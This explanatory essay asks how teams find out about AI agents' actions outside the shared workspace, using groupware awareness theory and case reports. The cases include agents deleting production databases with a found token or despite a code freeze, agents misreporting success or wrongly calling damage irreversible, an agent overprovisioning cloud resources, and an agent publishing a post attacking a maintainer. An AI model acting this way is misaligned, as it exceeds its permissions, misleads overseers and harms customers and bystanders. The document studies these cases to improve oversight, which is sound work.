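# How Teams Learn What AI Agents Do Outside the Shared Workspace

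## Agent actions that the shared workspace does not show

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by operating other programs. It reads files, runs commands, sends messages and changes settings, often in many steps without a person approving each one. Teams now give agents work that people used to do, and they follow that work through a shared record such as a code repository, document or project board. An agent can write to this record, but it can also email a customer, open a ticket with a supplier or rent a larger server, and those actions do not appear in the record unless someone adds them. Otherwise, the rest of the team has to find out another way, which may take weeks or never happen.

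A language model produces only text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) describes how that text becomes action. The model receives descriptions of the available tools, such as a file editor, web browser, database or remote service, and writes a structured request to use one, known as a tool call. A separate program, the harness, executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the task ends. The harness may also ask the user to approve a call before executing it. Anthropic divides its coding product the same way, with Claude as the model and Claude Code as the harness.

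A team's shared workspace is the place its members watch as their common record. A cloud account's list of databases is not part of it if nobody on the team opens that page from one month to the next, because changes there go unnoticed. Researchers on groupware, meaning software for people who work together, use "workspace awareness" for an up-to-the-moment understanding of what others are doing in the workspace, and "feedthrough" for what observers learn from seeing an object change.

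An external effect is a change that an agent causes in any system or person outside the shared workspace. The US standards institute NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) concerns agents that affect "external state", a similar but wider notion that NIST defines as persistent changes outside the agent system itself. A commit, a saved change to a code repository, alters external state but is not an external effect, because the team watches the repository.

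An agent's external effects differ mainly in where the evidence ends up. Emails, chat posts to outsiders and calendar invitations leave evidence with the sender and the recipient, and nobody can take back what the recipient has read. Support tickets, orders and bookings are records in other teams' or vendors' systems, and those teams or vendors decide who may see them. Calls to third-party services send data to an outside program or make it do something, and even the person running the agent may struggle to trace them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a call may pass data to a further service, or schedule an action for later, without the tool's interface showing either.

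Changes to cloud resources (the servers, databases and storage that a company rents) tend to show up in its spending. Changes to permissions or credentials affect who or what has access, for example by sharing a folder, adding an administrator or creating an access key. These changes may cause no symptoms until someone uses the access. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the harm an attacker could do through ten office tools and rates sharing a file at its highest level, above sending an email.

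A tool's name is not enough to tell whether a given call has an external effect. In that same grading, an email's reach depends on the recipient in the call, so one tool can send an internal note or a message to a customer. Rescheduling a calendar event is harder to grade, because the program has to look up the event to find out whether any participants are outsiders.

It is unclear how much of what agents do falls into these categories. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 public agent tools into those that read, analyse or act on their surroundings, and estimated that the acting tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The estimate is based on downloads rather than actual calls, and the acting tools include file editors, whose work often stays in the workspace. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude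 Code*, a summary of Anthropic's own usage research, reports that irreversible actions, such as messages to outside recipients, are a tiny fraction of the total. But reversible actions can also happen outside the workspace and go unnoticed. For example, if an agent moves a database to a more expensive tier, the company can reverse the change in minutes, but its staff may not learn of it for weeks.

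### An invented example: the staging deployment

In this invented example, a software team keeps a staging deployment, a private copy of its product for testing changes before release. One Thursday afternoon, it stops working. A developer types "fix the failing staging deployment" to an agent and goes into a meeting.

The agent finds a wrong value in a configuration file, corrects it and commits the change, but staging still fails. It emails a customer contact who has been testing a feature on staging to say that it will be down until evening. It opens a support ticket with the vendor of a payment service whose test server is returning errors, and pastes in part of a log. It registers a webhook (an automatic message from one service to another) so that the vendor's service will notify the team's deployment server whenever the service's status changes. Finally, it moves the staging database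 to a more expensive tier because an import of test data kept running out of memory, and by five o'clock staging works.

| What the agent did | Where the trace lies | Who can see it without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Committed a configuration change | The team's repository | The whole team |
| Emailed the customer contact | The sending account's outbox and the contact's inbox | The contact; the developer, if the agent used the developer's account |
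| Opened a vendor support ticket | The vendor's support portal, perhaps with a confirmation email | The vendor's staff; anyone with a login that shows the ticket |
| Registered a webhook | The settings of the vendor's service; later, entries in the deployment server's log | Administrators of that service; anyone who reads the server's log |
| Moved the database to a dearer tier | The cloud provider's console, its audit log and the next invoice | Colleagues with console access; whoever handles the invoice |

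Only the commit reaches the repository, and it is misleading by itself. A colleague who reads it on Friday sees a one-line correction followed by a working deployment, and reasonably concludes that the wrong value was the only problem. Everything recorded in the workspace is accurate, but nothing there shows that anything else happened.

The steps in the example need not be mistakes either. A careful engineer might have taken all five, and would probably have mentioned them to teammates in conversation. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a similar request, "fix the failing tests", in which the agent runs tests, reads files, edits code and runs the tests again, all inside the project. The staging task extends beyond the project because part of the cause lies outside it.

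Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can restore the old version, but Anthropic notes that this covers only file changes, not actions on databases, remote services and deployments. Rewinding the session would bring back the broken configuration file but leave the email, the ticket, the webhook and the larger database as they are. A person can correct some of these by hand. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) separates "write" tools, whose changes someone can correct later, from "destructive" tools, whose changes nobody can reverse. By these definitions, moving the database to a more expensive tier is a write, and sending the email is destructive even though it destroys nothing. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it.

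### Delegator, colleagues and outsiders

Three groups of people may learn of an external effect. The delegator is the person who gave the agent the task, here the developer in the meeting. Colleagues are the other members of the delegator's team. Outsiders are everyone else the effect touches, such as the customer contact, the vendor's staff, or another department.

A discovery channel is the way a person first learns of an effect of an agent's action. It may be the agent's report, an alert, a symptom such as a fault or an odd log entry, a bill, a complaint or a later audit. Discovery delay is the time between the effect and when that person first learns of it. Both terms apply to one person and one effect, so "the team found out in two hours" may mean that only one member did.

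The delegator has the best source of information, the agent's own account of what it did, and can scroll back through the session if that account seems thin. But the account can be wrong. Zhong and colleagues cite a case in which an agent reported no problems right after erasing a file. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) tested 16 models on tasks in simulated everyday apps and checked each agent's messages against the resulting databases. Runs that reported success on an unfinished task or claimed an action the agent never took made up 27.4% of the total in a clean environment. That share rose to 61.4% once they planted hazards, such as a contact's contradictory instruction or an error that left it unclear whether a change had gone through. Failed runs rose by about as much, from 30.5% to 68.7%, so most of the increase probably came from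 there being more failures to misreport. They also measured claims about things that did not happen, whereas in the staging example the agent left out things that did. Still, the closing message alone is a weak source, and some runs did not have one.

Colleagues never saw the prompt, so they learn what the agent did only if the delegator tells them or they find out by accident. On Monday, one of them learns of the email, four days late, when the customer contact calls to ask whether staging is back. Another sees the cloud charge when handling the invoice at the end of the month. The webhook may go unnoticed until somebody investigates unexplained requests on the deployment server.

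An agent's actions can be somewhat easier to see when the agent belongs to a whole team. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that works under its own account in a company's chats, documents and bug trackers. One participant described colleagues arriving in the morning to a batch of notifications about comments the agent had left in their documents. Because the team watched those documents and received notifications, the delay was only one night.

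People outside the team often learn first what an agent did. The customer contact knows about the email as soon as it arrives, though the contact may well assume the developer wrote it. Outsiders can then act before the team knows. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of a supplier who acts on an offer that the sender later withdraws. Withdrawing the offer doesn't undo the supplier's action. In the staging case, the customer might cancel a Friday test session because of the email, and a colleague who learns of the email on Monday would be too late to correct that.

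### Warned, told, finding out, never finding out

A person may learn about an effect of an agent's action before it happens, when it happens, afterward, or never. Discussions of agent oversight tend not to distinguish these four cases. A warning beforehand gives the person time to object. Notice at the time may come with the effect itself or in the agent's report at the end of the same run. A person who finds out afterward may do so through a symptom, a bill or a customer.

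The discovery delay is *t*₁ − *t*₀, where *t*₀ is the time the effect happens and *t*₁ is the time the person learns of it. The delay is negative if the person was warned beforehand, close to zero if they were notified at the time, and positive if they found out afterward. It is undefined for someone who never finds out, so an average over the delays that people remember leaves out the worst cases. In the public incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the cases in which the affected user stayed unaware came from security researchers, because the users did not know there was anything to report.

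Approval prompts cause a good deal of the confusion because they show the call an agent wants to make, which may not reveal the call's effect. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that asks to run an ordinary build command on a project with a malicious component. The prompt contains only the build command, but running it lets the component read the user's private login key and change the user's command-line settings. The user approved the command without any warning of these effects.

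Labels on tools could in principle help teams identify actions outside the shared workspace. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a tool's publisher attach four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with an open-ended set of external entities. The project acknowledged in a blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that "external" might mean outside the company network or just beyond the local machine, depending on where the tool runs. It also reported that no client program displayed the hints as context in its approval prompts.

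Many tools have no hints to display. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools in July 2026 and found that 26.0% had none of the four hints, or 47.2% after leaving out one publisher that accounted for 45% of the collection. The standard treats a tool without hints as potentially destructive and open to the outside world. A harness that followed this default would warn about so many harmless tools that users would soon stop reading the warnings. Hints also apply to a whole tool, so they can't distinguish an email to a colleague from one to a customer.

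Some agent harnesses now ask users for approval less often. According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. The delegator can at best learn of the actions the classifier allows as they happen. Colleagues cannot learn of them this way because they do not see the prompts or reports on the delegator's screen.

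### Why a record is not yet awareness

All five actions in the staging example left records, most of them precise. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that when an agent makes a structured call to an outside service, the service can authenticate the caller and record the request. Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result of a session in a plain text file. Someone with access to all the records could reconstruct the Thursday afternoon minute by minute.

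The agent's session file is stored on the computer of the developer who delegated the task, where colleagues can't open it. The ticket is in the vendor's portal, where a colleague with a login has no reason to look that day. Audit logs record which account did what in a system and when, but they help only if somebody opens them or something forwards their contents. If the agent used the developer's account, a colleague who happens to find the ticket may take it for the developer's own work and have no reason to ask what else an agent did that afternoon.

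Trofimov and Novikov's formal model of agent software similarly separates events in the world from the running program's observations of them. A payment has either gone through or not, whether or not the program can confirm it. If the agent's request to open a vendor ticket times out and the agent sends it again, the vendor may now have two tickets while the agent's report lists one. In that case, even a delegator who reads the report carefully will get the count wrong.

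## What groupware theory says about actions nobody sees

In the 1990s, groupware researchers began to ask how people who work together keep track of one another, and what they lose when they work through software from different places. Gutwin and Greenberg (2001), in *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, gathered the answers into one framework. They drew on earlier research and on their own observations, which they call informal, including nine pairs of people laying out a newspaper, about six hours in a student newsroom and about four hours with air traffic controllers in Calgary. The framework is more a vocabulary for designers than a predictive theory. It covers only human collaborators, but it can still help identify the point at which a colleague fails to learn what an agent did, although it can't show how often that happens.

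### What workspace awareness leaves out

Gutwin and Greenberg define workspace awareness as an understanding of "another person's interaction with the shared workspace" as it happens. They limit the term in two ways. First, it covers people and what they do to the workspace, not the state of the workspace itself. A colleague who sees that the staging deployment works again, but doesn't know who repaired it or how, lacks workspace awareness. Second, it covers only events inside the workspace, within the time and space of the group's task.

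These limits exclude all four external effects in the staging example from workspace awareness. The customer's inbox, the vendor's portal, the webhook settings and the cloud console are outside the team's workspace, and a colleague who reads the repository on Friday does so after the task has ended. The team could have had perfect workspace awareness that Thursday and still not known about the email, the ticket, the webhook or the larger database.

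The limits make sense in the setting Gutwin and Greenberg had in mind, where two to five people work at the same time from different places, creating and arranging objects on a flat, medium-sized surface such as a whiteboard or a page layout. Nearly everything that matters in that kind of work happens on the surface. A code repository has never held such a full record of the work, since engineers have always emailed customers and resized servers without leaving a mark in it.

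Even on a shared surface, people find it harder to stay aware of each other through a computer than across a table. Gutwin and Greenberg give three reasons: screens and mice convey only a fraction of what people at a table can see and hear, software often fails to show even the information it has, and actions on a computer give off less information to begin with. *A Framework of Awareness for Small Groups in Shared-Workspace Groupware*, an earlier version of their framework, compares picking up an object and taking it off the table with selecting it and pressing the delete key, which is quicker and gives onlookers much less to notice.

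An agent's tool call goes further in the same direction, because it is a short piece of text, and a call that deletes a storage volume can look much like one that lists files. *Design for Individuals, Design for Groups* (1998), by the same two researchers, describes the underlying conflict. Individuals want powerful ways of acting, groups need information about each other, and designers often support one at the expense of the other. Tool calls are an extreme case. The developer typed one sentence and the agent took five actions, but colleagues had only one commit to learn from.

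### Bodies, objects and talk

Gutwin and Greenberg describe three ways in which people pick up what others are doing. One is to see or hear them do it. People's bodies give off information whether or not they mean to inform anyone, and the framework's term for this is consequential communication. In an example taken from Norman, an aircraft captain reaches across to the first officer's side and lowers the landing-gear lever. The officer sees the movement without paying attention to it, so both pilots know what has happened. In a study of flight crews they cite, pilots spent over 60% of their time looking at a partner's display while the partner was using it.

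An agent has no body, so colleagues could not see it produce any of the four effects. If anything, seeing the developer misled them. The developer was in a meeting, and nobody who sees a person in a meeting supposes that the person's account is emailing a customer.

Software can give an agent a visible stand-in. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed Gutwin's framework to build an agent that works on a canvas in the design program Figma. A small character floats where the agent is working, and each change appears on the canvas as the agent makes it. Ten professional designers each used it in one session of about 90 minutes. All ten could anticipate the agent's next steps, and five noticed before it finished that it had misread the task. One said, "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening."

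This is decent evidence that watching works for agents as it does for people, but the watcher was always the delegator, and the agent did everything on the canvas in front of them. Without such a canvas, delegators can lose sight of an agent too. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, a participant felt there was little visibility into agents' background activity, especially when several ran at once.

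People can also learn about an action from the object it changes, without watching the actor. This is called feedthrough, because the change that shows the actor the result also shows it to onlookers. Gutwin and Greenberg observed it in the Calgary control centre. The departures controller cannot follow everything the arrivals controller does, but sees an aircraft's status on the display change from "approaching" to "landed" and infers what the other controller has been doing.

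All four external effects changed some object, so feedthrough was available in principle. The difficulty is who was looking at the object:

- The email changed two mailboxes. The customer contact watches one of them and learned of the email at once, while the team had no reason to look at either.
- The ticket appeared in a queue that the vendor's staff read every day. To them it was perfectly good feedthrough.
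- The webhook changed a settings page that hardly anyone opens. It later adds lines to the deployment server's log, where a colleague may notice them without being able to tell where they come from.
- The larger database changed an entry in the cloud console and, weeks later, a figure on the invoice. The invoice is feedthrough with a delay of up to a month, and it reaches whoever handles invoices.

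The air traffic example also depends on everyone in the room knowing whose job it is to land aircraft. When the departures controller learns that a plane has landed, they can therefore infer that the arrivals controller handled it. A colleague who notices that a database has been enlarged can't infer who did it in the same way, because several people may have the access.

Even the commit, which the whole team could see, may have made matters worse. Gutwin and Greenberg rely on the psychologist Neisser's model of perception as a cycle, in which what people already know directs where they look, and what they find changes what they know. For example, an air traffic controller who expects a flight looks for it at the edge of the screen. A colleague who thinks the one-line correction was the whole repair has no reason to look at the cloud console.

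The remaining route is talk, or intentional communication. Gutwin and Greenberg found that people mostly told each other what they were doing when somebody asked or when the group was dividing up the work. Much other talk informs people who are not part of the conversation. Navigation teams on navy ships talk over an open circuit that everyone can hear, and experienced members listen in to check on junior ones. People also talk aloud to no one in particular as they work. Pairs laying out a newspaper said things like "I'm going to cut this article", and controllers on the London Underground cursed or sang scraps of songs in ways that still informed others in the room.

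The agent in the staging example communicated on purpose, sending a clear email to the customer and a detailed ticket to the vendor, but it sent neither to the team. On an open circuit, colleagues would have overheard both. Copying the email to a shared team address would also have let them see it, but nobody had set that up. The webhook and the database change involved no conversation to overhear.

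Much of what an agent writes between tool calls resembles talking aloud, but it appears in the delegator's session, which nobody else can see. Colleagues could have asked the agent what it was doing, as they would ask a person, but they did not know it was running. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025), a review of agents in data-analysis software, found that very few of them shared their status. Those systems are not office agents with email accounts, so the finding is only suggestive, but it is consistent with office agents rarely sharing theirs. People pick up the habit of talking aloud by working beside others, whereas an agent does it only if somebody has built or instructed it to.

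### When reach exceeds view

Gutwin and Greenberg also list what people keep track of. For the present, the list includes who is in the workspace, what they are doing and with what goal, and where they are working. Two of the elements under "where" matter most for agents. View is the part of the workspace a person can see, and reach is the part they can change. Gutwin and Greenberg note that "sometimes a person's reach can exceed their view".

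They say little more about it, and their setting doesn't require much more. On a large digital whiteboard, a person may be able to use a small overview map to move objects that lie outside the detailed part on the screen. But that person still can't reach past the edge of the whiteboard, and somebody else can scroll to the objects and look.

This is as close as the framework comes to the problem of external effects, and it needs extending in two ways. First, an agent's reach covers whatever its tools and credentials let it change, including mailboxes, portals and cloud accounts outside the workspace. Second, the colleagues' view matters more than the agent's own. In practice, agents act beyond both views. An agent whose request to the vendor times out has acted beyond its own view, since it cannot tell whether a ticket exists. An agent that successfully registers a webhook has acted beyond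 the view of everyone else on the team.

Awareness of reach, meaning knowledge of where another person can change things, may be the easiest kind of awareness for a team to maintain about an agent. Gutwin and Greenberg advise designers to update a display as often as the information in it changes, and a list of an agent's tools and permissions changes far less often than its actions. Colleagues who knew that the developer's agent could send email and resize databases would at least have known where to look on Friday. The list would also have to describe credentials, because an agent that can run commands on the developer's computer can reach anything the developer's stored logins can reach, even if none of its listed tools can.

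### Reporting on purpose or sharing by default

Dourish and Bellotti (1992) asked in *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces* how awareness information should reach the people who need it. Collaborative writing systems of the time mostly relied on users to deliberately report what they did. The version-control program RCS, for example, had users describe each change, much as programmers now do in commit messages. Dourish and Bellotti saw three problems with this. The person writing the report does the work while others benefit. The writer chooses what to include without knowing what the others need. And the report arrives when the writer sends it, which may not be when anyone wants it.

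Other systems assigned people roles, such as author or reviewer, and limited each role to certain operations. If a reviewer can only comment, her colleagues know she hasn't rewritten the introduction. Dourish and Bellotti point out that a role shows what kind of work someone is doing but not its content. They disliked roles because people renegotiate them all the time.

"Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces" (Dourish and Bellotti, 1992) favors shared feedback, in which the software automatically collects information about each person's activity and shows it next to the work itself, for others to look at when they need it. The evidence came from ShrEdit, a text editor that showed everyone's typing to the others as it happened. Groups of three designers, in separate rooms with an audio or video link, spent 90 minutes planning an unstaffed post office. On the videotapes of four groups,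 designers stopped typing to watch each other, joined in and went back to their own parts, without roles or formal reports.

The designers also talked almost constantly, often to describe what they were doing, so shared feedback did not replace deliberate reporting even in the study meant to show its value. Dourish and Bellotti also had no comparison groups using a different editor. Their study informally measured colleagues' awareness of one another during a single session.

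The case against deliberate reporting changes when the writer is an agent. The burden on the writer nearly disappears, because an agent can describe every step with little computing. The burden on readers remains. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026), citing Dourish and Bellotti, notes that awareness takes effort both to share and to consume. Reports that take no effort to write will also tend to multiply. Choosing what is relevant probably gets harder, because an agent told only to "fix the failing staging deployment" has no indication that somebody in another office has to explain the cloud bill. The same paper recommends targeted communication to the people who need it, which is sensible if the sender knows who they are.

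Dourish and Bellotti had little reason to worry about false reports, since their designers could see the text for themselves. Lia and Roy Dipta's tests, in which agents made false reports, showed that this is a serious worry with agents.

Sharing by default avoids some of this. The harness executes every tool call, so it can record the email and the database change whether or not the model's report includes them. But shared feedback also requires the information to appear where people already look, and a repository has no obvious place for external effects. Somebody would have to add one, such as an entry beside the commit that lists the email, the ticket, the webhook and the new database tier. It would also need a filter, because the four calls that matter would be hard to find among several hundred, most of which only read files.

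So for agents, sharing by default works better for facts, and deliberate reporting works better for reasons. A harness can record that the database moved to a more expensive tier. Only the agent is likely to report that an import of test data kept running out of memory, which a colleague needs to know before reversing the change. Their account of roles is also more attractive for agents than it was for people. If an agent cannot send email, colleagues can rule out a stray email without reading anything. The agent will not mind the restriction, though its delegator might. On that Thursday, a restricted agent would have had to stop and wait for the developer to come out of the meeting.

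### Can the framework stretch this far?

An obvious objection is that Gutwin and Greenberg explicitly set out to describe small groups working at one surface at the same time. A team that uses agents works over days and across many systems, and its members seldom look at the same thing. Every mechanism in the framework fails for an email sent from a server, but that may show only that the email falls outside the framework's scope.

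A second part of the objection seems to me harder to answer, and it comes from Gutwin and Greenberg themselves. They assume that people in a small group want to stay aware of all the other members. For large spaces with many people, they point to a different model, in which people should be less aware of others the farther away they are. A team running a dozen agents is closer to the large space. Nobody on it wants to follow every tool call, so the goal cannot be awareness of every action, and the framework offers no way to choose which actions people should be aware of.

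The time limit is easier to relax. Dourish and Bellotti argued in 1992 that a workspace can show past as well as present activity, and gave change bars, the marks in a margin beside altered text, as a primitive example. A reader who arrives later sees the information where the change happened. *A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces* (Tam and Greenberg, 2006) developed the idea for people who follow changes over time rather than as they happen. Both papers still assume that the change is in a document or workspace that the reader opens.

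The limit to one workspace is harder to remove. Gutwin and Greenberg claim that the basic structure of their framework can describe other kinds of awareness, but their examples are knowing who is around and following a conversation, not noticing changes in outside systems. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (2026), a survey of scientific collaboration between people and agents, cites both classic papers for a broader definition, in which awareness is the visibility of actions, intermediate states, errors, decisions and consequences. "Consequences" would cover the customer's inbox. But this definition sets no boundary, and designers need one to decide what to display.

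The list of questions does carry over. Gutwin and Greenberg sort the elements of awareness under who, what, where, when and how, and one can ask these questions about any effect in any system. For the database in the staging example, they are as follows.

| Question | Where a colleague could find the answer |
|---|---|
| Who changed it? | The cloud provider's audit log, which names an account, possibly the developer's |
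| What did they change? | The audit log or the cloud console |
| Where is it? | The cloud account, if the colleague thinks of looking there |
| When did they change it? | The audit log |
| How did it come to be this size? | Earlier entries in the audit log, if the company has kept them |
| What goal was the change part of? | The agent's session file, on the developer's computer |

Most of the answers exist, mostly in one place. The exception is the goal, which Gutwin and Greenberg call intention and list under "what". A colleague would need that answer most before returning the database to its earlier size. The list gives designers a reasonable specification of what a notice about an external effect should contain, but it helps the colleague less. People at a whiteboard can ask who moved a drawing because they can see that it has moved, but nobody asks who enlarged a database until they learn,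 from an invoice for example, that it is larger.

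## Case reports: who found out, how, and after how long

Groupware theory explains how a team can miss an agent's action. Case reports add dates and sometimes record when a particular person learned of the action. A single case can show one way that a team finds out late, but not how common it is. People mostly publish incidents that were damaging or embarrassing, and they can't report effects that nobody has discovered.

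The people who write these reports often have something at stake. The founder in the first case had already contacted lawyers when he published his account, and the company he blamed had customers to reassure. In six cases from 2025 and 2026, the known dates are for when delegators, the companies running the agents, or outsiders found out, not when a delegator's colleagues did.

### PocketOS: a deleted production database

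Jer Crane runs PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for him in the company's staging environment. When it hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single request to Railway. The volume held the production database, the live data that PocketOS's customers relied on. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

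Crane does not say how he first noticed the deletion. He says that within ten minutes he had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and its head of solutions on X, so he noticed it in under ten minutes. At least two records showed the deletion, the agent's session log and an event in Railway's dashboard. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* recounts that Crane later opened both for an interviewer. He may have found out from one of these records, or because PocketOS's software stopped working.

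The agent's written confession made the story famous, but Crane already knew about the deletion when the agent wrote it in reply to his question about why it had deleted the volume. ServiceNow, which sells software for supervising agents, warns that such an explanation can be fluent and still have no causal connection to what happened, and recommends reading the session log instead.

The agent wrote in its confession that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If the guess had been right, the deletion might well have gone unnoticed for longer, because no customer uses staging. Crane would have learned of it only from the agent's report or when somebody next needed the missing volume. He probably found out within ten minutes because the request did so much damage.

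The rest of the story took a week:

- **Friday 24 April.** The agent deletes the volume in the afternoon. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* confirms the date.
- **Saturday 25 April.** Customers arrive at rental firms to collect vehicles, and the firms have no record of who they are. Crane restores a three-month-old backup. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he writes that Railway still cannot tell him whether it can recover the rest.
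- **Sunday 26 April.** Crane posts that Railway has recovered the data.
- **Tuesday 28 April.** Railway publishes its own account, four days after the deletion by the count of Information Age.
- **Friday 1 May.** Railway announces a change to the way it handles such requests.

The rental firms had no part in the agent's task, but they suffered most of the harm. Crane does not say whether he warned them on Friday evening or they found out at the counter. He spent Saturday helping them rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails held in other companies' systems. One effect surfaced only after he restored the old backup. His newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected this to take weeks to sort out.

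Railway learned of the deletion from its customer. Its API had carried out the agent's request as it would any other with a valid token, so Railway had an exact record of the event from the start but no reason to look at it until Crane complained.

The accounts of the recovery do not quite match. On Saturday, Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume itself, so they had vanished with it. On Tuesday, Abdelwahab gave Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, whether or not a customer sets up backups, and that the deletion had made the backups "look unavailable" in the interface. By then, the customer had all its data back. Both men may have been right about what they could see. Crane was going by Railway's interface and documentation, while Railway's staff knew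 about copies that customers could not see. The rental firms still spent that Saturday without three months of bookings.

Customers waited about two days from deletion to recovery, although both sides describe a 30-minute repair. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane said Cooper got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out, and that Cooper confirmed 30 minutes from the time they connected. But Crane had alerted Cooper publicly on Friday. He quotes Cooper's dismayed reply, then complains later in the same post that Cooper has not personally responded to the incident in public. The 30 minutes probably run from a direct conversation on Sunday.

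Crane also learned too late how much the agent could change. He had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he would never have stored it had he known that it could delete production volumes. He blames Railway for not offering narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one workspace or one project did exist, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Either way, even Crane, who started the agent, did not know its reach, which Gutwin and Greenberg list among the things people keep track of about each other.

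### Railway's 48-hour soft delete

Before the incident, when a person deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying the data, so the person could change their mind. But Railway destroyed the volume at once when a program sent the request through the API.

In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer asked Railway to recover a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. That volume may have been deleted by a person or an ordinary program rather than an agent. But the employee's answer is hard to reconcile with Railway's later recovery of a volume that PocketOS's agent had deleted through the same API.

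Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that volume deletions through the API would now also wait 48 hours. This is a soft delete, which marks data as deleted but keeps it for a set time so that it can be restored. Railway said it made the change after seeing an agent delete a production database with a token found on a developer's machine. According to Abdelwahab, the company also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups, so that they would no longer appear to be lost.

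Crane found out about the deletion after ten minutes, which was already too late under the old rule. Under the new soft-delete rule, he could have undone it himself. The undo works only if someone with the access to reverse the deletion finds out within 48 hours.

Railway's 48-hour recovery period does not help a team notice a deletion sooner. If an agent deletes a volume at four on a Friday afternoon, the part of the week when PocketOS lost its database, ordinary recovery is no longer possible after four on Sunday. A team that works Monday to Friday would have only the rest of that Friday afternoon to notice. This matters little for a production database, because its customers will notice the loss, but it matters more for an archive or a test volume that somebody opens once a month. The period also covers only volume deletions.

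### Replit: a true report with a false ending

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a service that writes and runs software for its users. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody was supposed to change the live system, but the agent ran unauthorized commands and deleted the live database.

The agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and wrote that it had destroyed months of work in seconds, Fortune (2025) reported. It told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work, but he recovered the data by hand. He concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced new safeguards on X.

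It is unclear how Lemkin first learned of the deletion, or how long after it happened. He may have noticed that data was missing and asked the agent, or the agent may have told him unprompted. The difference matters because if an agent reports its mistakes only when asked, the delegator has to suspect something first.

Lemkin's agent correctly reported what it had done but wrongly said that it could not be reversed. Most concerns about agents' reports are that they are too optimistic. In Lia and Roy Dipta's tests, agents claimed successes they had not achieved, and *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes an agent that told a developer it had reverted a configuration file change when it had not. An overly pessimistic report can also do harm. A user who believed Lemkin's agent might have started rebuilding months of work by hand, or wiped whatever remained to start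 over.

PocketOS had a similar problem because Railway's interface made the backups look lost. In both cases, the person who discovered the deletion did so quickly but then misjudged the damage. Learning what an action did can take a very different amount of time from learning that it happened, and a single figure for discovery delay measures only the time taken to learn that it happened.

### An oversized database and a six-month delay

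The third case has the longest known delay and the most ordinary cause. A developer asked Claude Code to set up servers and storage for a development dataset on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The agent did not check the size of the data, the available price levels, or the developer's existing resources. According to Al Hasan and Biswas, it chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and created duplicate web hosting and storage. It gave no warning about cost, and the task appeared to have succeeded.

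The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. An appropriate setup would have cost roughly $30. If the database cost $375 a month throughout, it accounts for $2,250 of the bill and the duplicates for about $150.

Anyone who opened the Azure account could have seen the database and its price, but nobody had a reason to open it, because a database that is too large still works well for its users. They soon notice when a database is deleted.

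Cloud invoices usually arrive monthly, so someone should have noticed the charge within about a month. It is unclear why nobody did. The charges may have gone to a company account that somebody else paid, or the developer may not have read the earlier invoices. In either case, the person who could recognize the charge would not have seen it, which is common at work. Whoever pays the bill sees a figure under "databases" and cannot tell that $375 is absurd for this database.

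Al Hasan and Biswas rate the incident as critical, which they define as immediate and irreversible harm. "Immediate" fits badly, because on the first day the mistake had cost about $12 and the developer could have ended it in minutes. It became expensive because the charges kept accumulating and nobody noticed. A $50 spending alert would have gone off on the fourth or fifth day.

The record covers only what the delegator knew. It does not show whether the developer had colleagues who used the same account, or whether one of them had wondered about the database and assumed there was a reason for it.

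### A post about a matplotlib maintainer

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent working under its own account proposed a change to the code, and Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice against AI contributors.

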